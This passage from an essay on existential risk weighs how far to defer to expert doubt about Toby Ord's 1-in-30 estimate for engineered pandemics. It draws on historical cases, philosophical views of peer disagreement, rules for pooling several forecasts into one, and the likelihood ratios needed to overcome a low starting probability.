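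This looks like fractionated expertise. Rutherford had decades of feedback on what happens when particles hit atoms, but none on reactions that nobody had discovered. He would have doubted atomic power in 1933 whether or not a chain reaction was possible, so his doubt was very weak evidence that it wasn't. According to the same report, Lord Kelvin, an older and equally famous physicist, had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity by 1907 and remained unconvinced that radium atoms turn into other elements. Rutherford was right about radium, but he later made a similar mistake about atomic power.

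The ozone layer is only a partial example of mistaken expert doubt. In 1973 James Lovelock, a British scientist who had detected chlorofluorocarbons in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that these gases, then widely used in refrigerators and spray cans, presented no conceivable hazard. A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that sunlight breaks the gases apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Companies that made or used the gases resisted the idea for years, but many scientists took it seriously much sooner, and in 1976 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported it.

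In 1985 a British team reported that the ozone above its Antarctic station had been falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted a hole there, so even the scientists who accepted the danger had missed its most dramatic effect. Like Rutherford, Lovelock had wrongly dismissed a danger before anyone had proposed how it might work. We can learn more from the later resistance about companies with a product to sell than about expert doubt.

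### Colliders and nuclear winter

Physicists' doubt that particle colliders could destroy the Earth has held up well. Before a collider opened in New York State in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the planet. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon at even higher energies for billions of years. One objection was that anything a cosmic ray created would fly off into space, while a collider might make something slow enough to stay. Physicists responded that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop such objects and still exist.

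The Earth's survival since then adds almost nothing to their case, because it would have had a 99.9 percent chance of surviving even if the colliders had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it. The physicists' doubt deserves trust because it depended on things they could observe. If dense stars had been missing from the sky, the physicists would have had to reconsider. Critics of Ord can make a similar argument about natural pandemics, based on the long survival of the human species, but not about engineered ones.

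Nuclear winter is still in dispute. Sagan and his colleagues based their 1983 warning on a model of a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. It predicted months of freezing weather on land. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed much milder cooling. They still thought the cooling could seriously damage harvests. An observer in the late 1980s would probably have counted this as a case where the doubters were right.

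The dispute reopened after 2006, when researchers began using modern climate models that cover more of the upper atmosphere. In these models, sunlight heats the smoke and lifts it so high that it stays there for years. Such models produced the estimate of over 5 billion deaths mentioned earlier. Researchers who expect milder effects think that fires would send much less soot that high. The disagreement is now largely about how much smoke a burning city makes and how far it rises, which nobody can test at full scale. Forty years of work by good scientists have improved the models a great deal, but the scientists still lack the feedback that would show whose predictions are right.

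### Why a list of cases can't give an error rate

Counting cases like these would overstate how often expert doubt fails. The error rate is the share of all doubted claims that turned out to be true, but a list of famous cases contains many doubted claims that turned out to be true and very few that turned out to be false. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true, so they are wrong 1 percent of the time. If writers remember 8 of the 10 true claims and only 5 of the 990 false ones, experts will seem to have been wrong in 8 of the 13 remembered cases, or 62 percent of the time.

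Most false claims about new dangers leave no trace, because a few specialists dismiss them, nothing happens, and nobody writes a history. The fears about colliders are an exception because they were vivid and reached the newspapers. The record is also distorted in the other direction. When people act on a true warning, the disaster may never come, and the warning can then look like a false alarm. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons, so nobody will see what would have happened to the ozone layer if they had believed the manufacturers instead of the warning.

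If experts wrongly dismissed a warning of extinction, nobody would survive to record the mistake. Any record of doubted extinction claims would therefore show the doubters right every time, however large the risks had been. Smaller disasters don't have this problem, so a researcher could learn something by collecting warnings about dams, drugs or epidemics before the outcomes were known and waiting to see what happened. But the result would apply only to similar warnings, about dangers that people had often seen before.

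### "Experts have been wrong before"

Proponents of an outlier estimate often cite experts who were wrong, such as Rutherford. Gregory Lewis (*In defence of epistemic modesty*) would ask them, "How are you better?" He accepts that experts make mistakes, but asks whether the flaw that makes experts unreliable affects their critics any less.

Lewis argues that attempts to explain away the experts fail this test in several ways. The flaw may remove only one of the experts' advantages, such as their forecasting record, and leave them knowing much more about the subject than the challenger. It may affect the challenger just as badly. Political bias in economics, for example, affects amateurs too. Even if the flaw affects only the experts, they may still be more accurate overall. Drug companies want favourable results, but those are easier to get with a drug that works. And if one group of experts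 is hopeless, another may deserve more trust than the challenger and also disagree with him.

The lack of feedback on existential catastrophes is clearly no reason to prefer Ord's estimate, because Ord has had no more feedback than anyone else. The complaint that most virologists have never thought about extinction is a better reason, since Ord has thought about it for years. But the superforecasters had also thought about it, over four months of a tournament, and their estimate was about 260 times lower than his. Dismissing them too requires another reason. Their poor record of forecasting AI progress is such a reason for AI risk, but a proponent who cites it should also say how well his own forecasts did on the same questions.

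Szilard had a better answer to Lewis's question than most people, because he could name a mechanism that Rutherford hadn't considered. Lewis says the natural way to test such an insight is to publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. Szilard told several physicists, who showed no enthusiasm, and his first candidate for the element, beryllium, turned out to be wrong. He also worried about what others might do with the idea, so he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Physicists changed their minds quickly after uranium fission was discovered at the end of 1938. Relying on the experts' reaction in 1934 would have given the wrong answer about Szilard, though it would have worked for nearly everyone else who claimed to have seen something the professionals had missed. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians are wrong more often than not.

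Szilard's secrecy has a parallel in biosecurity, where some researchers say the details of their worst scenarios are too dangerous to share. They could still present their case in confidence to a few specialists with no stake in the answer, then report how much those specialists' views changed.

Lewis's question applies to critics too. Self-selection, for instance, is a poor reason to dismiss only the worried specialists, since it also affects skeptics. If neither side can answer the question, both sets of opinions lose weight. This doesn't make Ord's number more credible, but it weakens the case of a critic who uses expert doubt to justify a very low starting probability. For engineered pandemics, that critic must then rely much more on what specialists can show about particular stages.

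## Deciding how far to defer

Suppose a reader finishes Ord's chapter on pandemics and finds his estimate of 1 in 30 about right. She then learns that the median biorisk expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 percent. She now knows that other people disagree, but she hasn't heard a new argument. Deferring would mean changing her estimate because of who those people are, and she has to decide how much to change it.

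### Counting one's own view as one voice

Lewis gives the most demanding answer. He says that in nearly all cases, a person's estimate should follow the balance of opinion among her epistemic peers, who are as likely as she is to judge the question correctly, and her superiors, who are more likely to. She should give her own conviction no more weight than one other peer's.

His argument begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam still gives a probability of 0.8 that it is an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. Oliver has never seen the tree but knows that the two are equally reliable, so he has no reason to favour either and should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 0.6 too. Adam can't object that this ignores what he saw in the leaves,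 because his 0.8 already reflects it.

We can score each forecast by squaring the gap between it and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the midpoint forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't an oak, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the midpoint scores 0.36. The midpoint beats their average by 0.04 in both cases, so someone with no idea which of them is right about this tree will do better, on average, by splitting the difference than by picking one of them.

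Philosophers call this the equal-weight view, and its best-known version is from Adam Elga of Princeton in 2007. Elga asks a person to imagine the disagreement before she has thought about the question, and to estimate how likely she would be to be right. Between peers the probability is one half, but circumstances can change it. If Adam had left his glasses at home, Beatrice could have said in advance that he would probably be the one to make a mistake.

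Someone who disagrees with an expert should give the expert's view more weight than her own. Lewis compares an amateur with a sundial and an expert with an atomic clock, because once someone has read the clock, checking the sundial adds almost nothing. This applies even to an amateur who has studied the subject a little. A student who has just taken introductory economics may think the minimum wage is clearly a mistake because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than that wage. Economists all know that argument, and a poll of 38 of them still found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage puts low-skilled workers out of work, so the student has probably missed something. By the same reasoning, a reader alarmed by the falling price of genome sequencing should assume that virologists know about it.

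If Ord joined the seven biorisk experts as an eighth peer, their median could rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent at most. Under this rule, he should lower his estimate to roughly that level, but a critic whose figure is far below 1 percent should also raise theirs to it. The critic could appeal to the superforecasters instead, but Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer when the plausible experts disagree.

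Averaging can also go wrong when people hold different information. Lewis credits an example to the software developer Hal Finney. Two coins have both landed heads. One person sees the first coin, another sees the second, and each reports a probability of one half that both are heads. The average is one half, but anyone who hears both reports can work out that the answer is 1, since a person who had seen tails would have said zero. Similarly, a virologist might know only that a terrible pathogen is possible, and a historian might know only that the survivors would never recover. Each might give a low probability for the whole catastrophe because they know nothing about the other stage, and the average would not reflect their combined knowledge.

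The bigger difficulty for this subject is finding the peers. When Lewis wrote the essay, he was working on global catastrophic biological risks, a field he described as so little studied that it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it had no settled methods or theories. In such cases, he suggests imagining that many reasonable people had examined the question and asking whether they would agree. This is a useful check on overconfidence, but it can't add any knowledge that the person doing it lacks.

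### Whether the original evidence still counts

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view makes the evidence irrelevant once two peers have disagreed about it. Suppose the leaves count against the tree being an oak, and 0.4 is the right estimate. Then Beatrice has read the leaves correctly and Adam hasn't, yet the equal-weight view requires both to move to 0.6. Kelly thinks the reasonable estimate depends on the leaves as well as the disagreement, so Adam should move further than Beatrice. He accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh everything else.

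But Adam also thinks he has read the leaves correctly, so telling them both that whoever reasoned better should adjust their view less gives neither anything to act on. Kelly's view is therefore more convincing as a way to judge who was reasonable than as advice to people in a dispute. Still, it explains why Ord's arguments are worth examining even after all the estimates are in, which is harder to see under Lewis's rule.

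Other philosophers would defer much more. As Worsnip explains, Linda Zagzebski and Michael Huemer hold that when a layperson can identify experts on a question, the experts' judgement should replace her own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Zagzebski takes the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A perfect reasoner might do slightly better by giving her own assessment a small weight, but real people overrate their own judgement and would give it too much weight, so they do better to give it none.

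Jennifer Lackey's main objection to full deference is that an expert might say something obviously absurd, and a layperson who had set aside all her own reasons would have to believe it. Worsnip thinks this objection is much weaker when the layperson defers to a consensus rather than a single expert. Many truths of physics sound absurd, and it is hard to imagine nearly all the genuine experts in a field agreeing on nonsense. He also finds full deference plausible for someone who is outright incompetent to assess the evidence. A person without the training to read climate data makes a mistake by trying to work out the cause of global warming from it, even if she happens to get the right answer.

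Full deference doesn't support a critic of Ord who favours a much lower estimate. Huemer advises suspending judgement when experts disagree widely, because an amateur probably can't settle a question that they haven't. Two groups whose medians differ by a factor of a hundred clearly meet that condition. Someone who followed Huemer here would reject Ord's 1 in 30, but would be no more justified in accepting 1 in 10,000.

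### Expert opinion as a starting point

A less drastic choice is to start with what other people think and revise that view as evidence warrants. In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead (2013) proposes first finding out what people who are trustworthy by clear and widely accepted signs believe about the question. One then identifies what information and analysis one can add, works out what those people would think after considering it, and adopts a similar view.

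An argument justifies leaving the common view only if it is strong by the standards of a broad group of trustworthy people, not just those of the person it convinces. Beckstead wants trustworthiness to be judged by public signs, such as success in a competitive field or respected scientific work, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. As a rough guide to who belongs in the group, he suggests the top 10% of people with an Ivy League-standard education. This group would usually defer to specialists on technical questions, so the specialists' opinion often becomes the starting point.

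He advises paying more attention to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons, and his best example is a folk remedy from Java. Villagers treated night blindness in children by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, but didn't regard this as part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the cure worked although the explanation was wrong. The example supports trusting practices that people have tried out many times. It gives much less support for trusting a bare estimate of extinction risk, since no process has weeded out the bad estimates.

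A great advantage of Beckstead's proposal is that people can test it. Someone with an unusual view can try to convince a range of impressive people by rational means and see whether it works. Convincing them matters more than winning the debate. A brilliant creationist could easily out-argue an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could have answered the creationist's arguments.

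The 2022 tournament came close to running this test for AI, and the worried experts barely changed the superforecasters' estimates. By Beckstead's standard, that counts against the experts' higher estimates, though the superforecasters did no better at persuading the experts. The written discussion left out the questions about engineered pathogens, so we don't know what the superforecasters would have said about them after hearing the other side.

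If nobody runs the test, the third step relies on imagining what sensible people would think, and it is easy to imagine that they would agree with you. Beckstead also admits that the method is weak where people won't consider an argument carefully. Extinction may be such a subject, because people readily dismiss it as science fiction. A proponent who says so still has to show that his audience refused to listen, rather than listened and remained unconvinced.

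### Whether the institution had reason to get it right

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) recommends looking at the experts' incentives. He thinks that attention to one's own place among the experts is a distraction. In his example, a person who sees a $20 bill on a quiet street should pick it up. But a bill that has been lying for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, because otherwise one of the thousands of people passing by would have taken it.

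Anyone who spots a mistake in the price of a large company's shares can make a lot of money by trading on it, and those trades correct the price. Thousands of well-equipped people look for such mistakes, learn quickly whether they were right, and need no one's permission to trade. Yudkowsky therefore accepts the market's short-term prices as if they were his own beliefs. At a central bank, by contrast, one committee sets the policy, its members get no bonus if the economy grows, and an outsider who knows better can't profit by correcting them. In a later chapter, Yudkowsky sorts the ways such systems fail into three kinds. In some, the people who decide aren't the people who benefit. In others, those who know the truth can't credibly pass it on to those who need it. In the rest, everyone is stuck in a bad arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone.

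Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. In a footnote to an earlier paper, he had called its monetary policy deranged because it was creating too little money. A friend asked how an amateur could know this when Japan also had an ageing population and heavily regulated markets. Yudkowsky answered that he had read economists' blogs, including Scott Sumner's, and judged that these critics understood the matter better than the Bank did. Less than a month later the Bank, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky says the economy had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3 percent, and that the old policy had cost trillions of dollars.

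Matthew Barnett checked these claims in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. According to the Japanese government's figures, real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in its trend after Kuroda took over, and inflation stayed below the Bank's 2 percent target until 2022. He objects that one of the book's two main examples of an amateur outdoing the experts doesn't show what it is supposed to show, though he doesn't think the Bank was wrong to create more money.

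Thorstad draws a stronger lesson in *Epistemics*, where he presents the episode as an argument for modesty. Yudkowsky claimed, based on some blogs, to have found a trillion-dollar mistake, and then took a rise in output as proof. Even Sumner, whom Thorstad quotes, thought "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, though he believed the new policy had helped.

The Bank has since reviewed the policy itself. In his speech *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, Kuroda's successor Ueda (2024) reports that the Bank's unconventional measures raised economic activity and prices "to some extent". The Reuters journalist Leika Kihara reports the review's estimate that the stimulus raised output by 1.3 to 1.8 percent on average. Japan's economy produces very roughly $5 trillion a year, so this is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or somewhat less than $1 trillion over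 a decade. The Bank was assessing its own policy, and a bolder policy might have achieved more. Still, the best guess is that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the mistake and exaggerated its size.

That is a mixed result for his method. He picked the better side in a dispute among economists, but he notes that Nobel laureates and earlier Japanese governments had made the same criticism, so he wasn't defying the experts as a body. He also calls the example cherry-picked, so it can't show how often an amateur who reasons this way is right.

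The incentives test is still useful because it shows where an institution's behaviour is weak evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, says that going against authority can make sense when many insiders know the critic is right but something stops them from acting on it. Governments' neglect of engineered pandemics might be an example. Preventing one doesn't win elections, so low spending on prevention is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

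Bad incentives explain why experts fail to act much better than they explain why experts doubt the risk, since a virologist who believes the risk is 5 percent is free to say so on a survey. Bad incentives may still make that doubt less reliable, because nobody pays virologists to estimate the risk of extinction or to correct a colleague's mistaken estimate. The same is true of Ord's estimate, which no market corrects because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end.

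### A share larger than the whole bill

All these views have to deal with estimates that seem too wild to take seriously. David Christensen, a philosopher at Brown University, invented the standard example in 2007. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that each share is $43. Another, whose arithmetic has always been just as good, gets $45. The first friend should become much less confident, since either of them could easily have made a mistake.

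If the second friend instead says $450, he is asking each person to pay more than twice the whole bill, since five shares of $43 make $215. The first friend can be almost sure that the mistake is his, and she needn't move halfway towards $450. This is consistent with the equal-weight view, because before dinner she would have said that whoever named a share bigger than the total would be wrong. She also knows that she isn't joking, but can't be as sure that he isn't.

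She can dismiss his answer because it breaks a rule they both accept, and she can see this without relying on the calculation they disagree about. The gap between $43 and $450 is not enough by itself, because if the total had been smudged, it would have shown only that somebody had made a large mistake.

Some risk estimates break such rules. A forecaster contradicts himself if he thinks extinction is more probable than an existential catastrophe, or if his figures for separate causes of extinction each exceed his total for extinction. An estimate can also contradict an undisputed fact. *Homo sapiens* has survived too long for natural pandemics to carry a 1 in 30 risk of extinction in every century, so anyone who claimed that they did would be as plainly wrong as the friend who said $450.

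Ord's figure for engineered pandemics doesn't contradict a long record of the technology or an agreed total that limits the risk, because neither exists. A critic may find 1 in 30 absurd, but mostly because his own estimate is low, and that estimate is what the two sides disagree about. If he uses it to dismiss Ord as a crank rather than a peer, and then cites the lack of peers on Ord's side to support it, his argument is circular. A proponent makes the same mistake if he dismisses the superforecasters because 0.01 percent seems complacent to him.

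An estimate's distance from other forecasters' estimates is some evidence of a mistake if there are enough other forecasters. Suppose every forecaster makes a wild error on 1 question in 50. If one says 1 percent, another says 50 percent, and one of them has made a wild error, either is equally likely to be wrong. Now suppose five say about 1 percent and one says 50 percent, and either the one or all five have made a wild error. If the five worked independently, the chance that they all did is about 1 in 312 million, so the outlier is about six million times more likely to be at fault. If the five copied one source, a single error could explain all their answers, and the odds are even again. An extreme estimate may also come from evidence that the others haven't seen. Its extremity is therefore a good reason to check for a mistake, but is seldom enough on its own to conclude that there is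 one.

### Does modesty defeat itself?

Lewis admits that most epistemologists, and most of his cleverer friends, reject views as deferential as his. If he should defer to his peers and superiors on nearly everything, he should apparently defer to them on this too and become less deferential.

He offers only partial answers. Some of his opponents may mean that a person is entitled to stick to her view, not that doing so makes her more accurate, in which case they don't really contradict him. He also notes that other theories have equally bad problems when applied to themselves. Someone who divides her confidence among several moral theories, for instance, can doubt whether that is the right way to handle moral doubt, and so on without end. In the end he exempts the rule from itself and apologises for the inelegance.

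Elga defended such an exemption in 2010, after deciding that his own view needed it. He compared a rule for forming beliefs to a consumer magazine that rates other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also recommends following a rival magazine that prefers another, readers can't follow both recommendations. A magazine has to rank itself first to give usable advice. The argument shows why an exemption isn't mere special pleading, but it would also justify exempting a rule of never deferring, so it doesn't help anyone choose between that rule and Elga's.

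The objection does less damage to moderate deference. Suppose someone thinks other people's opinions deserve a weight of 0.5 against her own, and finds that everyone else recommends a weight of only 0.1. If w is the weight she should actually use, and she applies it to this dispute as well, then

w = (1 − w) × 0.5 + w × 0.1

which gives a weight of about 0.36. Hearing from the others has made her less deferential, but it hasn't made her stop. Even if she had begun by recommending total deference, a weight of 1, the same equation would leave her at about 0.53. It assumes that weights can be averaged like any other estimate, which is debatable. But the widespread rejection of strong modesty is at most a reason to defer less than Lewis recommends. It gives nobody a licence to ignore experts, and hardly any of the philosophers who reject his view think that it does.

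### What happens when everyone defers

Another worry is that deference could make sense for each expert but still leave the group worse off. Suppose twenty biologists all put the risk from some line of research at 0.01 percent. Each then learns a different fact that, on its own, would have led her to say 1 percent. But each sees that the other nineteen say 0.01 percent, decides she must have misunderstood, and reports 0.01 percent. A survey would show all twenty agreeing on 0.01 percent, even though each has seen evidence that the risk is higher.

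Worsnip describes this kind of loss more generally. John Stuart Mill argued that societies get closer to the truth when some people are willing to challenge accepted opinion. Groups can also be wiser than their members, but only if the members judge somewhat independently. People who always defer may never learn to judge at all. Worsnip doubts that this makes it irrational for any one person to defer, since a field can need dissenters even though most of them are wrong.

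Lewis's solution is for people to keep two probabilities for a claim. The probability by their own lights reflects only their own assessment of the evidence, while the probability all things considered also takes other people's opinions into account. They should publish the first, so that others learn something from it and don't count the same opinion twice, and generally act on the second. A researcher can then spend years on an unpopular theory that she thinks is probably false, because the field gains if one of many such researchers is right. Lewis quotes Scott Sumner, an economist who works this way and whose blog Yudkowsky used to decide that the Bank of Japan was wrong. Sumner argues for his own theory as hard as he can, but says that a dictator should adopt the policy most economists favour, even if Sumner prefers another.

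Separating a person's own assessment of the evidence from their final view, which also takes other people's views into account, would clear up part of the dispute over Ord. If 1 in 30 is his own assessment, its distance from other people's figures isn't a problem, and it gives them useful information. If it is his final view, he should explain why he has moved so little towards their figures. Surveys should also separate the two, as the 2022 tournament partly did by collecting forecasts before any discussion.

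Lewis concedes that few people may be able to devote their careers to ideas they expect to fail, and that a deferential person will be slow to accept a new truth because she waits for her peers to accept it first. Usually the delay does little harm, and it protects her from the many new ideas that turn out to be false. But when only a few people have noticed a danger, the delay could be very harmful.

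### When to defer more, and when less

How far to defer depends more on the question than on the person. The case for deference is strong when the experts have considered the exact claim, find out quickly when they are wrong, and have independently reached the same answer. It is stronger still if the layperson can't follow the evidence, or if every expert already knows her best argument. A patient who doubts a common diagnosis because of a newspaper article should usually trust her doctor.

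She has less reason to defer if the experts are divided, if they were answering a different question, or if there is new evidence, especially if it has changed some of the experts' minds. A cheap test can make deference unnecessary. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the small lamps that doctors recommend for it did nothing for her. He had found no study of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs, and over the next two winters she got much better. One recovery doesn't prove that the bulbs caused it, but he risked only the $600. Beckstead likewise thinks his own method is weakest when the possible gain is large, the possible loss is small and the answer will come soon, but nobody can test an estimate of extinction that way.

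Expertise about facts also doesn't extend to values. Worsnip's example is an epidemiologist, who may know how a virus spreads but has no special authority on how to weigh infections against children's schooling. Ord's estimate also involves a value judgement, because he has to decide which losses short of extinction are drastic enough to count, and virologists have no special authority on that.

A reader doesn't have to defer equally on every part of a claim. Lewis mentions a compromise in which a person uses her own judgement to work out what a question depends on, then defers to the relevant experts on each part. In his example, astronomers and the first rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need. But whether space travel was possible depended on whether anyone could build an engine to produce that acceleration, and the astronomers were not experts on that.

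This compromise suits engineered pandemics well, because specialists know much more about the laboratory stages than about the later ones. A layperson should adopt their view almost entirely on whether a small group could make a dangerous pathogen, but her own reading of history can count for nearly as much as an expert's on whether the survivors would recover. If virologists persuaded her that the first stage is very hard, she could end up well below Ord's 1 in 30, and she would know which laboratory discovery should change her mind.

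## Calculating the starting probability and the evidence needed

A reader who has decided which experts to trust, and how much, may still have several probabilities, but the odds rule takes only one. She then needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one, and her choice of rule can affect the result more than her choice of experts.

### Five forecasts and three averages

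Suppose five specialists estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. Their invented answers are 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 20 percent. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 4.2 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1 percent. To get a third average, the geometric mean of odds, she converts each answer into odds, multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root:

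(0.000001 × 0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.00076

These odds are about 1 to 1,300, a probability of about 0.08 percent.

Ord's 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent, is 33 times the median and more than 40 times the geometric mean, but below the arithmetic mean. The same five people's estimates could therefore be used by a critic to call Ord's figure an outlier or by a proponent to call it slightly optimistic.

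The arithmetic mean is high because one forecaster's answer makes up almost 95 percent of it. If she lowered her answer from 20 to 2 percent, the arithmetic mean would drop to 0.6 percent, while the geometric mean would drop only from 0.08 to 0.05 percent. If the most skeptical forecaster went from one in a million to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.02 percent. If he said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other four said. Seven people in the 2022 tournament said zero for extinction from AI, so anyone pooling those answers geometrically has to leave the zeros out or replace them.

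### The case for each rule

The arithmetic mean is exactly right when one of the forecasters has the correct probability and the reader has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for a person who hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The arithmetic mean of those answers is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2 percent. The case for the arithmetic mean is stronger when the answers are further apart. If one engineer puts the chance of a balcony collapsing tonight at 10 percent and another puts it at one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 95,000, but most people would rightly stay off the balcony.

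But weighting the forecasts equally means treating the forecaster who said 20 percent as just as likely to be right as anyone else. If a reader gives her only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, her forecast adds 0.2 percentage points to the pooled figure instead of 4. Those 0.2 points alone are still twice the median, so even a little trust in a very worried minority keeps the pooled figure from being tiny.

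The arithmetic mean can also lose information that the forecasters have. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who suspect that a coin is biased. The coin is tossed twice. One person sees the first toss land heads and the other sees the second land tails, so between them they know the whole result. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives that result a one in three chance and gives the other two thirds to results that one of them has ruled out. The geometric mean gives the right result with certainty. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't consider this decisive, partly because other rules also pass the test, and partly because someone who knew all the other person's probabilities could usually work out what that person had seen.

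The geometric mean has a more useful property for calculating a burden. Suppose the five specialists all learn something with a likelihood ratio of 10. With the geometric mean, the reader gets the same result whether she applies the ratio before or after pooling the forecasts. The median also gives the same result either way when the number of forecasters is odd. The arithmetic mean gives 31 percent if she pools first and 16 percent if she pools last. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also increase the weight of the forecaster who most expected it, which makes 31 percent the right answer. That reply is consistent, but it makes the burden depend even more on one person.

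Either average can be adjusted further. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites studies in which forecasts scored better after "extremizing", which means pushing the pooled figure further from even odds. The usual reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) similarly reports that the arithmetic mean is, on average, not extreme enough. Raising the five specialists' pooled odds to the power of 1.5 would cut the probability from about 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 48,000. However, the extremizing studies came from forecasting tournaments, which can't show whether the correction helps with existential catastrophes. It would also be a mistake if all five specialists had read the same few papers.

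The median is the best match for the claim that most experts doubt an estimate, because at least half of them gave the median or less. One reckless answer or misplaced decimal point can't move it far in a large group. But it can hide a very worried minority.

No rule suits every case, so it makes sense to try all three and see whether the conclusion changes. In the real dispute, it doesn't. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* lists five estimates of biological risk besides Ord's: 0.01, 0.012, 0.17, 1.01 and 2.05 percent. They cover slightly different events and dates, and include natural pandemics. Their arithmetic mean is 0.65 percent, their median 0.17 percent and their geometric mean 0.13 percent. Ord's estimate is 5 to 25 times as high as these averages, so it is high under every rule, but how high depends on which rule the critic picks.

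The choice of pooling rule matters for AI too. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, two wordings of the question had medians of 5 and 10 percent but means of 16.2 and 19.4 percent, according to *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*. The higher figures came from the narrower wording, which counted only catastrophes caused by a failure to control AI. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, so a starting probability taken from this survey is uncertain by at least a factor of two before anyone chooses a pooling rule.

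### How strong the evidence has to be

Once she has a starting probability, the reader can find the strength of evidence she needs by rearranging the odds rule:

likelihood ratio needed = target odds ÷ starting odds

For Ord's estimate, the target odds are 1 to 29. From a starting probability of 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99), the ratio needed is 99 ÷ 29, or about 3.4.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 1 in 30 |
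|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 34 |
| 0.01% | 345 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 34,500 |

The kitchen smoke alarm described earlier has a ratio of 100. Evidence a thirtieth as strong would be enough for someone who starts at 1 percent. For someone who starts at one in a million, even two independent alarms of this kind, with a combined ratio of 10,000, would fall short.

We therefore can't tell how much evidence is needed to overcome expert skepticism until someone puts a number on that skepticism. Thorstad asks for "especially detailed and strong arguments", which could describe every row of the table. If he means the first row, a couple of decent pieces of new evidence might satisfy him, but if he means the last, hardly anything could. Two people can agree that the experts are skeptical and that Ord's evidence is fairly good, yet disagree about whether he has met his burden only because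 they started from different probabilities and never compared them.

The first and third rows match the tournament medians of the biorisk experts and the superforecasters. A reader who trusts both groups equally could average the two medians. The arithmetic mean is about 0.5 percent, which requires a ratio of 7, and the geometric mean is 0.1 percent, which requires a ratio of 34.

These ratios overstate Ord's burden, because the tournament asked only about extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction makes up half of the risk of existential catastrophe. The starting probabilities then double to 2 and 0.02 percent. Adjusting Ord's figure to end in 2100 also lowers the target to 2.6 percent. With both changes, the ratio needed falls from 3.4 to 1.3 for the experts, and from 345 to about 130 for the superforecasters. Reaching Ord's figure then takes very little evidence from the experts'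 starting point, but still takes a lot from the superforecasters'.

Even the superforecasters' figure was not very stable. Their median for engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten between a survey before the tournament and another after it. The fall also appears among those who completed both surveys, so it wasn't due to people dropping out. A critic would ask Ord for a ratio of about 34 using the first survey and 345 using the second. Perhaps four months of thinking about disasters improved the forecasters' judgement. But so large a shift suggests that the last digit of any such ratio is meaningless and that even the first may have little meaning.

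### When the experts' reasoning may be wrong

Someone who says that a catastrophe has a one in a million chance has usually relied on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

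The experts' report gives only one of these numbers, P(X | A), which is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In the paper's example, that number is one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

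For engineered pandemics, suppose the experts say one in a million. The reader allows a 5 percent chance that their reasoning fails, and thinks the risk would be 1 percent if it did:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

The starting probability is now about 0.05 percent, and the ratio needed to reach 1 in 30 falls from 34,500 to about 69.

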